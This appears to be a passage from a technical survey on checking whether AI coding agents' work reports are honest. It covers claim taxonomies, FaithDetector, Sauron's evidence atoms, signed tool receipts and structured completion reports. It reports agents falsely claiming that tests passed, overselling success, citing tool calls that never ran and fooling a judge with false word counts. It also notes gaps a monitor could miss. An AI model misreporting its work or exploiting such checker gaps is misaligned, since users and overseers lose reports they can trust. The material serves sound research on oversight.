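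A mismatch penalty can still apply to claims further down the table than this suggests, because it only requires refuting false claims. For example, one failed start disproves the claim that a plugin will always start normally, even though nobody can prove that claim. Refuting and confirming are about equally hard only in the last row.

### The claims that nobody could settle

Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 claims (14.2%) because the records did not establish the state of the work in question. These are separate from the 56 claims in the table that treat an intermediate result as proof. The records were enough to classify about 86% of the claims, even though a user had disputed every claim and the agent had conceded each time.

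The agent's concession doesn't settle whether these claims were false, because it is only another statement by the agent. Language models sometimes back down under pressure, so a few of the 56 claims may have been true.

In some respects, 86% is an optimistic estimate of a training checker's coverage. Yang and colleagues could read the rest of the conversation, where users often reported that the software still didn't work, but a checker that scores a report as soon as the agent delivers it can't. Yang and colleagues had also already excluded claims whose source material was unavailable, and they counted unsupported claims as settled even where no record contradicted them.

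The estimate is pessimistic in another respect, because Yang and colleagues worked from transcripts and could not restore the original environments. A grader in a training run has the agent's container and can list its files, run its programs and test unusual cases. That should help most with claims that the software works, which are also the largest group.

A checker can mistakenly treat gaps in the records as evidence against the agent. In Tang and colleagues' work, a first pass with GPT-5.4 produced 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass rejected 13,778 of them. The most common reason, covering 35.68% of the rejections, was that the model had faulted the agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the logged conversation. The "undetermined" verdict helps prevent this mistake, and more complete logging would make it rarer.

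### How common false claims are

To estimate how often reports contain false claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After removing messages that weren't work reports, they had 435. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

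| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 273 | 62.76% |
| One | 62 | 14.25% |
| Two | 43 | 9.89% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.10% |

The unfaithful claims are concentrated in a few reports. The paper's detector test, which used almost all of the same reports, covered 2,356 claims, and the published scores imply that 484 of them (21%) were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims account for 148 of these, so the 57 reports with three or more contain at least two-thirds of the total, or about six each. If the reward subtracts 0.2 for each contradicted claim, as in the earlier date-bug example, an agent with six such claims would lose 1.2, more than it could gain by completing the task.

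The 37.24% figure includes minor errors. In one report, for example, the agent's comparison of directories was usable except for a wrong count. Baumann and colleagues cite a separate analysis by the research organization Transluce, which found overselling of task success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That analysis appears to count only severe cases, and it counts sessions instead of reports, so the two figures don't conflict.

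Even so, false claims can take a lot of work to sort out. In 286 of the admitted cases, Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the agent delivered the report. The median case took three more user messages and 19 tool calls, and some took far more. These counts include work to repair the software as well as to correct the report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions.

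The 37.24% rate shouldn't be generalized to all coding agents, and Yang and colleagues say it isn't an estimate even for SWE-chat as a whole. Sampling one report per session gives reports in long sessions a smaller chance of selection, and some claims remained unresolved. The dataset covers early adopters who work in public and agreed to share their logs. If a developer abandons the agent's work without committing it, the log never enters the dataset, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing. Claude Code accounted for 85% of the sessions in the April 2026 release and 68.8% in September's, so the results mostly describe one product.

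It is also unclear whether inaccurate self-reporting is becoming more frequent. Tang and colleagues found that it made up a growing share of the episodes in their data between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes per user message fell, so agents may not be making more false reports than before.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues used the eleven types to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a complete report and the trajectory behind it, lists the checkable claims, compares them with the records, and returns a judgment on each with evidence and reasons. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

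| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. F1 combines the two into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. These scores imply that FaithDetector caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims with 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught 289 with 78 false alarms.

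The improvement is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49 percentage points for the difference in macro-F1. But the taxonomy may not be responsible, because FaithDetector also had to go through the report claim by claim, whereas the baseline could stop after finding a few problems or none. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the baseline found no clear problem.

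These results look much better than those of the LLM judges that Advani tested on customer-service runs, but FaithDetector had an easier task. The annotators decided each claim from the same session records that FaithDetector read, and Yang and colleagues excluded unresolved claims from the scoring, so the detector's input always contained the answer. Advani's judges had to infer the state of a database that they couldn't inspect. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores.

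A strict demand for evidence can cause false alarms. In one case, an agent reported that running `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had generated the file `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command then succeeded in the same directory. The command normally creates this file, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file existed. A grader with access to the container could have checked for the file directly.

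About 9% of FaithDetector's flags were false alarms, and in training that share would grow as the agent learned to make fewer false claims.

Yang and colleagues recommend using FaithDetector to support human review. They did not train an agent on its judgments, and they warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They propose training agents with feedback on individual claims while keeping the tasks fixed. This experiment would test Tang and colleagues' suggestion that current rewards favor working code and confident claims of completion over honest reports.

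## Splitting a report into claims and matching each to evidence

Before a checker can penalize a false claim, it has to separate the claim from the rest of the report, determine which record could confirm or refute it, and find that record. FaithDetector uses one model for all three steps. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes a system called Sauron that breaks the work into smaller steps and runs some of them in ordinary software. *FActScore* (2023) used the same basic idea earlier. It splits long machine-written text into atomic facts, each a single piece of information, and scores the text by the share of those facts that a knowledge source supports.

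Sauron grades an agent's run by deciding whether it met each criterion in a rubric, so the claims it checks come from its own investigator, a model that gathers evidence about the run. To check a work report this way, a trainer would turn each claim in the report into a criterion.

### How Sauron reaches a verdict

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but its trajectory contains 51 events and the rubric has 30 criteria. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data the agent retrieved.

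A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. The investigator then searches the trajectory and the final state, fetching a short piece at a time. It finds a total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data. Each finding then goes through five steps:

1. The investigator proposes an atom, which carries one claim, such as "the saved report gives an Amazon total of $1,147".
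2. It assigns the atom one of twelve evidence types.
3. It attaches a locator, such as a file path or an event number. If the locator doesn't fit the evidence type, Sauron rejects the atom without looking at the claim.
4. A separate verifier fetches the content at the locator and checks the claim. A program decides if the claim states exactly a fact that it can test, and otherwise a separate model call does.
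5. The evidence store saves the atom with its status and, if the verifier rejected it, the reason. A revised atom gets a new identifier, so the failed version stays on record.

The investigator can then propose a verdict on the criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if it cites verified atoms that support it. Here the two totals differ, so the criterion is unmet.

If the investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as unmet and flags the evidence as missing. A trainer should treat criteria with that flag as undetermined.

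### The twelve evidence types

| Evidence type | What the claim is about | What the locator must contain |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_call_presence` | The agent called a named tool | The call |
| `tool_call_absence` | The agent never called a named tool | The tool's name, marked as absent |
| `tool_argument_match` | What the agent passed to a tool | The call |
| `state_value_match` | A value in the environment | The path to the value |
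| `state_mutation` | An action took effect in the final state | The call and the path to the value |
| `temporal_ordering` | One event came before another | Exactly two distinct events |
| `trace_event_claim` | Information in the trajectory | The event |
| `final_response_claim` | What the agent's closing message says | The closing message |
| `trace_state_discrepancy` | Two sources disagree | A reference to each side |
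| `artifact_value` | A value in a file, or computed from one | The file, or a recorded Python run |
| `artifact_structure` | Whether a file exists, its type or its layout | The file, or a recorded Python run |
| `missing_required_action` | The agent skipped something it had to do | A marker for the absent tool or value, the closing message, or a Python run |

A claim about order needs two events as evidence. A single event can show that the agent looked up the Chase account, but not that it did so before reporting the total. With both events, a program can check the order just by comparing their positions.

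An absence claim needs a search of every recorded call, because any call left out could be the exception. One call is enough to prove that the agent used a tool, so for a presence claim Sauron checks only the events that the atom cites. The investigator can't cite its own empty search as proof of absence, because it may have searched for the wrong text or seen only part of the record.

Even a complete search supports conclusions only about what it covered. If the log contains no call to an email tool, the agent may still have sent an email from a shell script.

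A locator also has to point to something that supports the claim, not just to something the agent read beforehand. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

### How well Sauron works

The main test used 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 did personal-assistant tasks. People judged 2,586 criteria on these runs and found about 30% of them unmet. Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest existing verifier in the comparison, scored 0.92 and cost more. On criteria about what the agent did along the way, Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf scored 0.90.

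Most of this advantage probably comes from access to the trajectory, which Gandalf didn't have. On a smaller test set, hiding the trajectory from Sauron lowered its F1 by 0.15. Turning off atom verification, which made up about 40% of the cost, lowered it by only 0.03. Access to the trajectory therefore mattered much more than checking each atom against it, at least with an investigator this capable.

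A further test used 637 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had a planted fault and the other didn't. The faults included claims of actions that the agent never took. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%, even with the full trajectory. Gandalf did especially badly when the trajectory and the final state disagreed, flagging clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron did worst on events in the wrong order, where a simpler judge with the full trajectory made no mistakes. A mechanical test for ordering evidently doesn't help if the investigator picks the wrong events or never proposes the claim.

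Sauron did worse on real errors than on planted faults. It was tested on TRAIL, a collection of 148 trajectories in which people had marked the agents' mistakes, where it had no final state to inspect. On the general-assistant tasks, it located 73% of the errors, and it both located and correctly classified 44%. On the coding tasks, it located 43%, and it both located and correctly classified 10%. It still beat the other verifiers, but the 97% for planted faults is a poor guide to how many errors it would catch in ordinary coding work.

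Nobody has yet used Sauron's verdicts as a training reward. The planted faults included imitations of reward hacking, but no agent had learned to fool Sauron in particular.

### Splitting one sentence

Suppose the agent working on the date parser reports, "I fixed the parser and all tests now pass." It edited the parser at event 31 and started the tests at event 34. The output, at event 35, shows 48 passes and no failures. At event 37 the agent tidied the parser's code, and then it wrote its report. Using Sauron's types, a checker might split the sentence like this:

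| Claim | Evidence type | Locator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | `tool_argument_match` | Event 31 | Supported |
| The parser accepts 29 February 2024 | `artifact_value` | A Python run on the final files | Supported, if the run accepts it |
| Every test in the run passed | `trace_event_claim` | Event 35 | Supported |
| The run included all the tests | `trace_event_claim` and `artifact_structure` | Event 35 and the test files | Supported, if no test is missing |
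| The run came after the last edit | `temporal_ordering` | Events 34 and 37 | Contradicted |

The last row is there because of the word "now" in the claim "all tests now pass". The tests passed on an earlier version of the parser. The tidied parser may pass them too, but the claim is undetermined until the grader reruns the tests on the final version.

Comparing event numbers can miss later changes. For example, a search for edit calls wouldn't show that the agent had tidied the file with a shell command. A digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, is safer because in practice any change to the file changes it. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, accepts a passing result only if its digest matches that of the final source code. The same principle applies to other claims about a particular version, since Yang and colleagues require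 evidence to match a claim's object, conditions and state.

Criteria that apply to every item in a set also need separate handling. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, splits a requirement that every hotel offer free breakfast into one claim per hotel. Sauron requires evidence about the whole set, and in larger groups of criteria a separate model call judges whether the cited atoms cover it.

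An agent that says it "fixed" a bug is claiming more than that the 29 February test passes. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits a similar claim about a repaired function into two claims, that the agent resolved the reported bug and that it introduced no new defects. The second is an absence claim about everything the program might do, so no log is enough to confirm it.

### Splitting too coarsely or too finely

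If a checker treats a whole sentence as one claim, the evidence for its true parts can hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026), on automated fact-checking, describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third. It proposes treating the whole claim as refuted if any part is refuted, and as uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also found models accepting compound statements on partial evidence.

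Splitting too finely produces claims that are hardly worth checking. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, 2025) split "The String is a collection of poetry" into pieces such as "String exists". They also found that verifiers differ in the size of claim they handle best. With retrieved passages as evidence, one small model was most confident on claims containing a single fact and another on claims containing four. These were old models with at most eight billion parameters, so the best claim sizes probably don't carry over to current ones.

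The size of the pieces also changes the reward. Suppose a report makes four claims and one is false. If the reward is the share of supported claims, the report scores 75%. Adding eight trivial true claims raises this to 92%, although the report is no more honest. If the reward instead subtracts a penalty for each contradicted claim, splitting a false statement into more pieces can lower the score. If the agent never ran the tests, "I ran the tests and all 48 passed" could count as one false claim or as three. A trainer could avoid this by combining the pieces with the rule from *CREDENCE* and penalizing each original statement at most once.

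Splitting claims further doesn't reliably make a checker more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the evidence and labels. Splitting helped when each piece had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but could do harm when the evidence matched only the original claim. Sauron requires a locator for each atom, so its atoms meet the first condition.

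Splitting introduces some errors. *VetScore* (2026), which checks veterinary answers, examined 120 passages that a model had split and found problems in 11, including changed meanings and pronouns with no clear referent. Most of the problems were minor. If the agent wrote its report as a structured list of claims, the checker would have much less splitting to do.

### From a passing test to a finished task

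Even a correct set of atoms may not justify the conclusion the agent draws from them. Gao tested this by giving two language models archived records from 16 software checks. Some records were complete and others were missing, and the models only sometimes saw the text of the original issue. The models had to label each check's outcome, report the facts, and conclude no more than the records allowed.

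Of the 128 outputs, 122 gave a label, and every label was correct. But 16 of these 122 outputs misreported facts, and another 11 got the facts right but claimed more than the records supported. A checker that compared only the label with the record would have missed all 27, or 22% of the labeled outputs.

The opposite mistake occurred in one condition of another experiment, where the Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the correct verdict in only 32. In the other eight, it had the facts it needed but wrongly declined to give a verdict. A checker should therefore treat the facts, the verdict and the wider conclusion as separate claims.

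Gao also studied 118 attempts by two open models to repair real software, covering 31 tasks. An attempt counted as a supported completion only if the agent edited the code, claimed to be finished, passed two named checks on the final version, and passed both again afterwards. This is a strict test of the claim "all tests now pass". The published counts add up to 33 attempts that met it, and some of those still had not repaired the software.

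In one task, calling `flush()` on an output wrapper in Django, a web framework, had no effect. The call should immediately output any waiting text. In both attempts, the Qwen model made every write flush automatically but left `flush()` itself broken. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point. The writes had already caused one, so the test passed.

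When Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush()`, the patch failed. It also crashed on output objects that can write but not flush, which had worked before the patch. So the claim "the test passes" was true even though the claim "`flush()` works" was false. A checker needs evidence about the particular operation a claim names to tell the two apart.

In another Django task, an agent claimed a fix although neither check had produced a result. Its edit had broken a function that the test runner also uses at startup, so the runner crashed before it reached the tests. The crash refutes any claim that the tests passed, but it doesn't show whether the original bug remains, and Gao recorded the outcome as unknown. When Gao restored the old function during startup only, both tests ran and failed.

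These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Gao chose tasks that suited the question and designed many of the follow-up tests after seeing the patches. In several cases, the project's broader existing tests also caught the fault.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that limit this kind of overreach. First, the model that works out what a finished task requires is given the task and some information about the starting files, but never the agent's report or work, so the agent can't shrink the goal to "the provided tests pass". Second, the log alone can't establish whether a requirement about the delivered result was met.

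Their system found a fault in an attempt that had earned full reward on a benchmark. The task was to write a fast routine for a matrix calculation, and the benchmark tested the routine's correctness on one matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix for which the routine's answer violated the condition stated in the task.

### What a program can decide and what needs a model

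A model first has to choose the claim, the evidence type and the locator. A program can then check whether a call appears in the log, which of two events came first, whether a stored value equals the claimed one, and whether two digests match. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. A model proposes evidence with pointers into the trajectory, and a program rejects proposals that lack valid support.

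Programs can match text too literally. Sauron accepts a free-text value if the expected words appear anywhere in the stored text, so a check for "paid" could succeed on "unpaid". A program can also run correctly but test the wrong thing. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the task required version 1.36.8 of a software library. The model tested whether any tool output contained that number, found none, and marked a correct solution as refuted. The output of the version check was missing from the log, but other records could establish the version.

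A model's mistakes are mostly about meaning. In its main test, Sauron wrongly marked 44 criteria as unmet, 34 of them because it read the criterion more strictly than the human graders did. In one case, the criterion required the next billing date to be given as May 22, 2026. Sauron found "May 22" in the report but rejected it because the year was missing, which would penalize an honest agent in training.

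Models can also rely on the wrong source when checking a claim. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent computed the ranking incorrectly, and Sun and colleagues' verifier confirmed the answer using the agent's own computation. Text that an agent writes to persuade the verifier could cause similar errors in any check that relies on a model. In Sauron's tests, checking the exact claims with a model instead of a program made no difference to accuracy, though such claims were rare. The better reason to use programs in training is that persuasive wording can't affect their results.

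Sun and colleagues also require stronger evidence to refute a claim than to support it. A test that covers only part of a requirement can count in the agent's favor but can't refute the requirement. A mismatch penalty should follow the same rule.

A stronger model can avoid some of these errors. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, Terra corrected the mistake about the version number and no longer confirmed the wrong ranking. But both models approved a database repair after comparing it with the agent's own repaired database. Both also rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported `sys`, a standard part of Python, when the task had named only three other libraries.

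## Signed tool receipts and machine-readable completion reports

An agent's claims are much easier to check if it names the evidence for each one. But an agent can cite a tool call it never made, so the software that runs the tools also has to keep a record that the agent can't forge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that combines cited evidence with such a record.

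### How NabaOS checks "3 emails from Alice"

In NabaOS, the runtime (the software that executes the model's tool calls) writes a signed record of each call, known as a tool receipt.

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier, which the model can cite |
| `tool_name` | `email_search` |
| `input_hash`, `output_hash` | Digests of the search parameters and of the raw output |
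| `result_count` | 3 |
| `facts` | Sender: Alice; subject: "Deadline update" |
| `timestamp_ms`, `duration_ms` | When the call ran and how long it took |
| `signature` | A code computed from the receipt and a secret key |

The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice:

1. The runtime runs the search, gets three emails and writes the receipt.
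2. The model receives the raw output and the receipt's identifier.
3. The model replies that Alice sent three emails. It adds a tag that labels the claim as direct tool output and cites the receipt.
4. A verification engine looks up the receipt and checks its signature. It then compares the number in the reply with `result_count` and the name with `facts`.
5. Both match, so the user sees the reply with a label showing that it passed.

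If the model had written "5 emails", the receipt's count wouldn't match. If it had never searched, the receipt it cited wouldn't exist. A claim that there were no emails needs a receipt with a count of zero. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" should be tagged as an inference, and the engine then checks only that the emails it is based on exist. Other tags cover comparisons, outside sources and claims with no evidence.

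Even the simple claim can pass the check when it is false. If the agent had searched for "deadline" and found two emails from Alice and one from Bob, the count would still be 3 and Alice would still be among the senders. The engine would have to count the emails by sender to catch the error.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both `result_count` and `facts`. An agent with a shell on the machine that stores the receipts, as a coding agent might have, could therefore change either field without invalidating the signature. A trainer who copies the design should sign every field and store the receipts where the agent can't access them.

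### How many planted errors it caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each kind.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a sender's name | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
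| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The engine also raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but these six rates average 87%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The engine also missed some invented calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt is a mechanical check. The misses probably come from reading the reply, since the engine has to recognize a claim before it can look up the receipt.

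Models also don't always supply the tags, which appeared in about 92% of Claude's responses, 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. NabaOS treats an untagged response as having no evidence, which is a sensible warning to a user. In a training reward, though, untagged claims would count as undetermined and go unpenalized, so an agent could avoid mismatch penalties by leaving out the tags. The reward would need a separate penalty for missing tags, like the one Poolside applies to malformed tool calls.

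The planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, because most of them change a value that the receipt records. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies agents that extract data from datasheets, reports a similar problem. Its detector found every planted failure, but perfect recall was guaranteed because the planted faults removed exactly the tool calls that its rules check for.

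*AgentLens* (2026) gives naturally occurring examples from reviews of coding agents. Some final reports claimed that tests or code checks had passed despite recorded failures, which a receipt would expose. In other cases, the agent ran only a few targeted tests when the user had asked for a full build. A receipt for those tests would be valid and every number could be right, so the checker would need to know what the user had asked for to catch the problem.

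### A call that never ran and a call that failed

NabaOS's receipt has no field for whether the call succeeded. An attempt to send an email gets a receipt even if the mail server returns an error. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, adds this information. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call with two flags: `executed`, for whether the tool ran, and `ok`, for whether it reported success. In a mismatch penalty, the flags could settle claims about a single call like this:

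| What happened | `executed` | `ok` | "I ran it" | "It worked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returned a normal result | true | true | Supported | Supported, if the tool's result is reliable |
| The tool returned an error | true | false | Supported | Contradicted |
| The server rejected the call before running it | false | false | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The server crashed during the call | true | false | Supported | Undetermined |

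An agent that says "I ran the tests and they failed" is honest if the tests ran and failed, but not if the tool call crashed. After a crash, the receipt doesn't show whether the action took effect. A server may have sent an email before it went down, for example. Epistemic Guard doesn't count such a call as support for a claim of success, but this lack of support is not enough to penalize the claim as false. The flags can also be wrong, since Epistemic Guard records a call as executed if the server rejects it with a non-standard error code.

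Epistemic Guard uses a small language model to find claims of completed actions in a reply, then looks for a successful receipt with the same kind of action and the same target. It judged 93.2% of 250 benchmark replies correctly. However, 100 of the 250 came from models with no tools, so receipts played no part in judging them.

Epistemic Guard's accuracy fell to 76.7% on 60 replies from agents with live tools. It caught 25 of the 26 false replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 truthful ones. Six of these false alarms involved tool names it didn't recognize. The other seven were honest reports of the form "attempted X, but failed". The program split these at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success. Maxwell accepts this error rate because a false alarm leads to only one retry. In training, such false alarms would punish the admissions of failure that a mismatch penalty is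 supposed to encourage.

### Attaching a receipt to the right claim

An agent can cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim. For example, it could test two versions of a program and cite the first version's passing result for the second. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this swap by computing one digest over the exact words of the claim, their position in the answer, the source passage and its version, and the steps that led to the answer. If any of these changes, the digest no longer matches.

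The design caught 1,275 of 1,280 test swaps, such as moving a claim to another receipt or substituting an older source. The combined digest caught 99% of the swaps that moved a claim, while a citation with a separate log caught only 18%.

But an intact receipt doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues also wrote 16 misleading claims designed to pass a simple rule that accepts a claim if it shares enough words with the source. All 16 passed, and all had valid receipts. On a set of 384 claims and passages, a word-overlap rule accepted 32% of unsupported claims, while a rule that also checked for conflicts between the claim and the passage accepted 7%.

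### When the record misstates what ran

These systems assume that the runtime records events accurately. A signature shows that the runtime wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is correct.

A command passes through several layers of software on its way to a program, and any of them can alter it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed shell calls from Claude Code and Codex sessions on Windows. Of 11,982 calls with features that make alteration likely, such as backslashes or very long text, 10.0% changed before they ran. One common change merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran without a reported error.

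In one test, 13 models each wrote a correct command to commit code with a message that contained quotation marks. Only 1 of 39 runs produced a commit with the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent falsely claiming success. If the runtime signs the command as the model wrote it, the receipt will support those false claims. The receipt should record what the program received.

On Linux, tools that pass the command directly to the Bash shell changed none of more than 160,000 calls. Tools that retype or rewrite the command, including OpenHands and SWE-ReX, changed some. A trainer can therefore avoid many of these changes by choosing a tool that passes commands directly to Bash and testing it first.

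A command can also arrive intact and do nothing. Programs return a number called an exit status when they finish, and 0 normally means success. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested commands that ask a question before they act. When the software around the agent closed the program's input, so no answer could arrive, 18 of 156 commands (11.5%) returned 0 without doing what the user had requested. For example, `rm -i`, which asks before it deletes a file, left the files in place. Seven of the eight agent tools in the study close the input when no terminal is attached.

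The remedy was to keep the input open and tell the agent when a program was waiting for an answer. On tasks built around such questions, this cut five models' false claims of success from 34 to 9 without any training. Some false reports therefore come from poor information, so improving what the agent sees is a better first step than penalizing it.

A tool can return a wrong answer, and the runtime will still sign it. Agents often fail to notice. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated the result as a problem in about 91% of trials with an obvious fault, such as a timeout, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. A grader can catch some of these errors by checking the final state independently.

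### A completion report as a training target

Epistemic Guard's false alarms on honest failure reports show a drawback of checking prose. A form with fixed fields would avoid these errors, because a program can read "status: failed" without interpreting a sentence. No published training run uses a completion report that a program scores field by field against tool records, so this design is a proposal.

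Agents will fill in such a form if asked. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave Claude models small coding tasks with either an ordinary request or a contract that specified what to report. With the contract, the share of reports that listed changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, the share that listed commands run rose from 7% to 70%, and the share that listed known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. In four further runs with a fixed template, the agents filled in every section. Runs with the contract used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. Every run completed its task, so the study doesn't show whether agents fill in the form honestly after failing a task.

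The form should have fields for files changed, commands run, results, revision tested and work left undone. The revision field matters because agents often report that code works when they haven't run it. In the AgentSWE study, Wang and colleagues found six unsupported reports on agents built from scratch, four of which covered code that had never run in its final form. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each test result to the code version, the test program version and the environment. The runtime can record all three when the test starts.

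Suppose the agent that tidied the date parser after its 48 tests had passed also edited a settings file. It might submit this report:

| Field | Agent's entry | What the program compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | `parser.py` | Diff of the starting and final files, which also lists `settings.toml` | Contradicted |
| Commands run | Receipt 34 | The receipt and its `executed` flag | Supported |
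| Results | 48 passed, 0 failed | Complete output for receipt 34 | Supported |
| Revision tested | Final version | Digest of the code at the time of the test and at the end | Contradicted |
| Work left undone | None | A trial with 29 February 2023, which the parser should reject but accepts | Contradicted |
| Notes | "The fix is robust and ready for release" | Nothing | Undetermined |

The first field shows an advantage of a form over prose. If the instructions require the agent to list every changed file, leaving one out makes the list false. In an ordinary message, the agent could mention the parser, say nothing about the settings file, and make no false claim. *ExecCritic* (2026) similarly requires agents that write tests to list every test they add. The grader rejects incomplete lists before running the named tests on a clean copy of the code.

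A program can score the first four fields almost entirely from the diff, the receipts and the digests. "Work left undone" is harder to score because someone must first prepare a list of requirements with a check for each one. An agent can still misreport any requirement that has no check. The program should also penalize false admissions, such as marking a tested version as untested. Otherwise the agent could avoid every penalty by reporting that it had finished nothing.

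A completion report shouldn't earn credit for the number of commands or tests it lists. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that rewarding an agent for following a good working process can teach it empty rituals. For example, an agent could rerun the same test command several times so that a judge believes it has repeatedly tried to fix a problem. The training reward therefore includes program-checked penalties for such behavior and no positive reward for avoiding it. A reward for completion reports could likewise subtract for false entries and add nothing for long lists.

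The runtime could fill in several of these fields itself. This would be better for users because software copies a file list more reliably than the agent does, but fewer fields would then depend on the agent's honesty. The fields most worth training on require the agent to interpret its work, such as which requirements it has met and what its tests established. In their study of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues similarly propose that a claim of completion should include the required work, the conditions the agent tested and the checks that remain.

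Free text is still useful because a fixed form can't anticipate everything a user needs to know. But in the notes, the agent could invent a cause for the bug or call the fix "robust", and the program would have nothing to compare these claims with. A trainer could split the notes into claims and check those that have evidence. The user should see the rest labeled as unchecked.

### Honesty outside the form

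An agent could learn to fill in the form correctly and still mislead the user in its ordinary messages. The closest training evidence is from OpenAI's *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model to write a separate report after its main answer, listing the objectives it should have met and whether it met them. An LLM judge, which didn't use tool receipts, rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

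In one experiment, the task was to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Over the same training run, the model's confessions became more accurate, until nearly all of them admitted such failures. In one example, the model gave false word counts in its letter to the user and admitted in its confession that they were wrong, and it was rewarded for both.

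Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report bad behavior without preventing it, and that a rigid structure may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. A completion report with fixed fields could miss such problems too.

Training on reports can affect a model's other behavior, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prevents this by training honesty in added weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer. With shared weights, honesty could spread from reports to ordinary messages, but this is not guaranteed.

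Whether honesty training spreads beyond the training task may depend on what the agent believed when it made the claim. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes in question answering, which made them more honest in other settings. The paper then used questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the wider improvement disappeared when the model was trained to give admissions that were correct but contradicted its beliefs, and much of it returned when the admissions matched its beliefs but were factually wrong.

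This was supervised training on factual questions, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning with agents. But it suggests caution in penalizing claims that are false only because of misleading tool output. An agent that saw exit status 0 and reported success believed what it said. Penalizing that report may teach it about exit codes without making it more honest.

A trainer could test whether the agent is also honest outside the form by giving it new tasks without asking for the form and checking its closing messages against the tool receipts and final state. The trainer should also run this test on an agent trained on the same tasks with only the outcome reward. Otherwise, the trainer couldn't tell whether the form had made the messages more honest or the agent had just become better at the tasks.

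## OpenAI's training on tasks that cannot be completed

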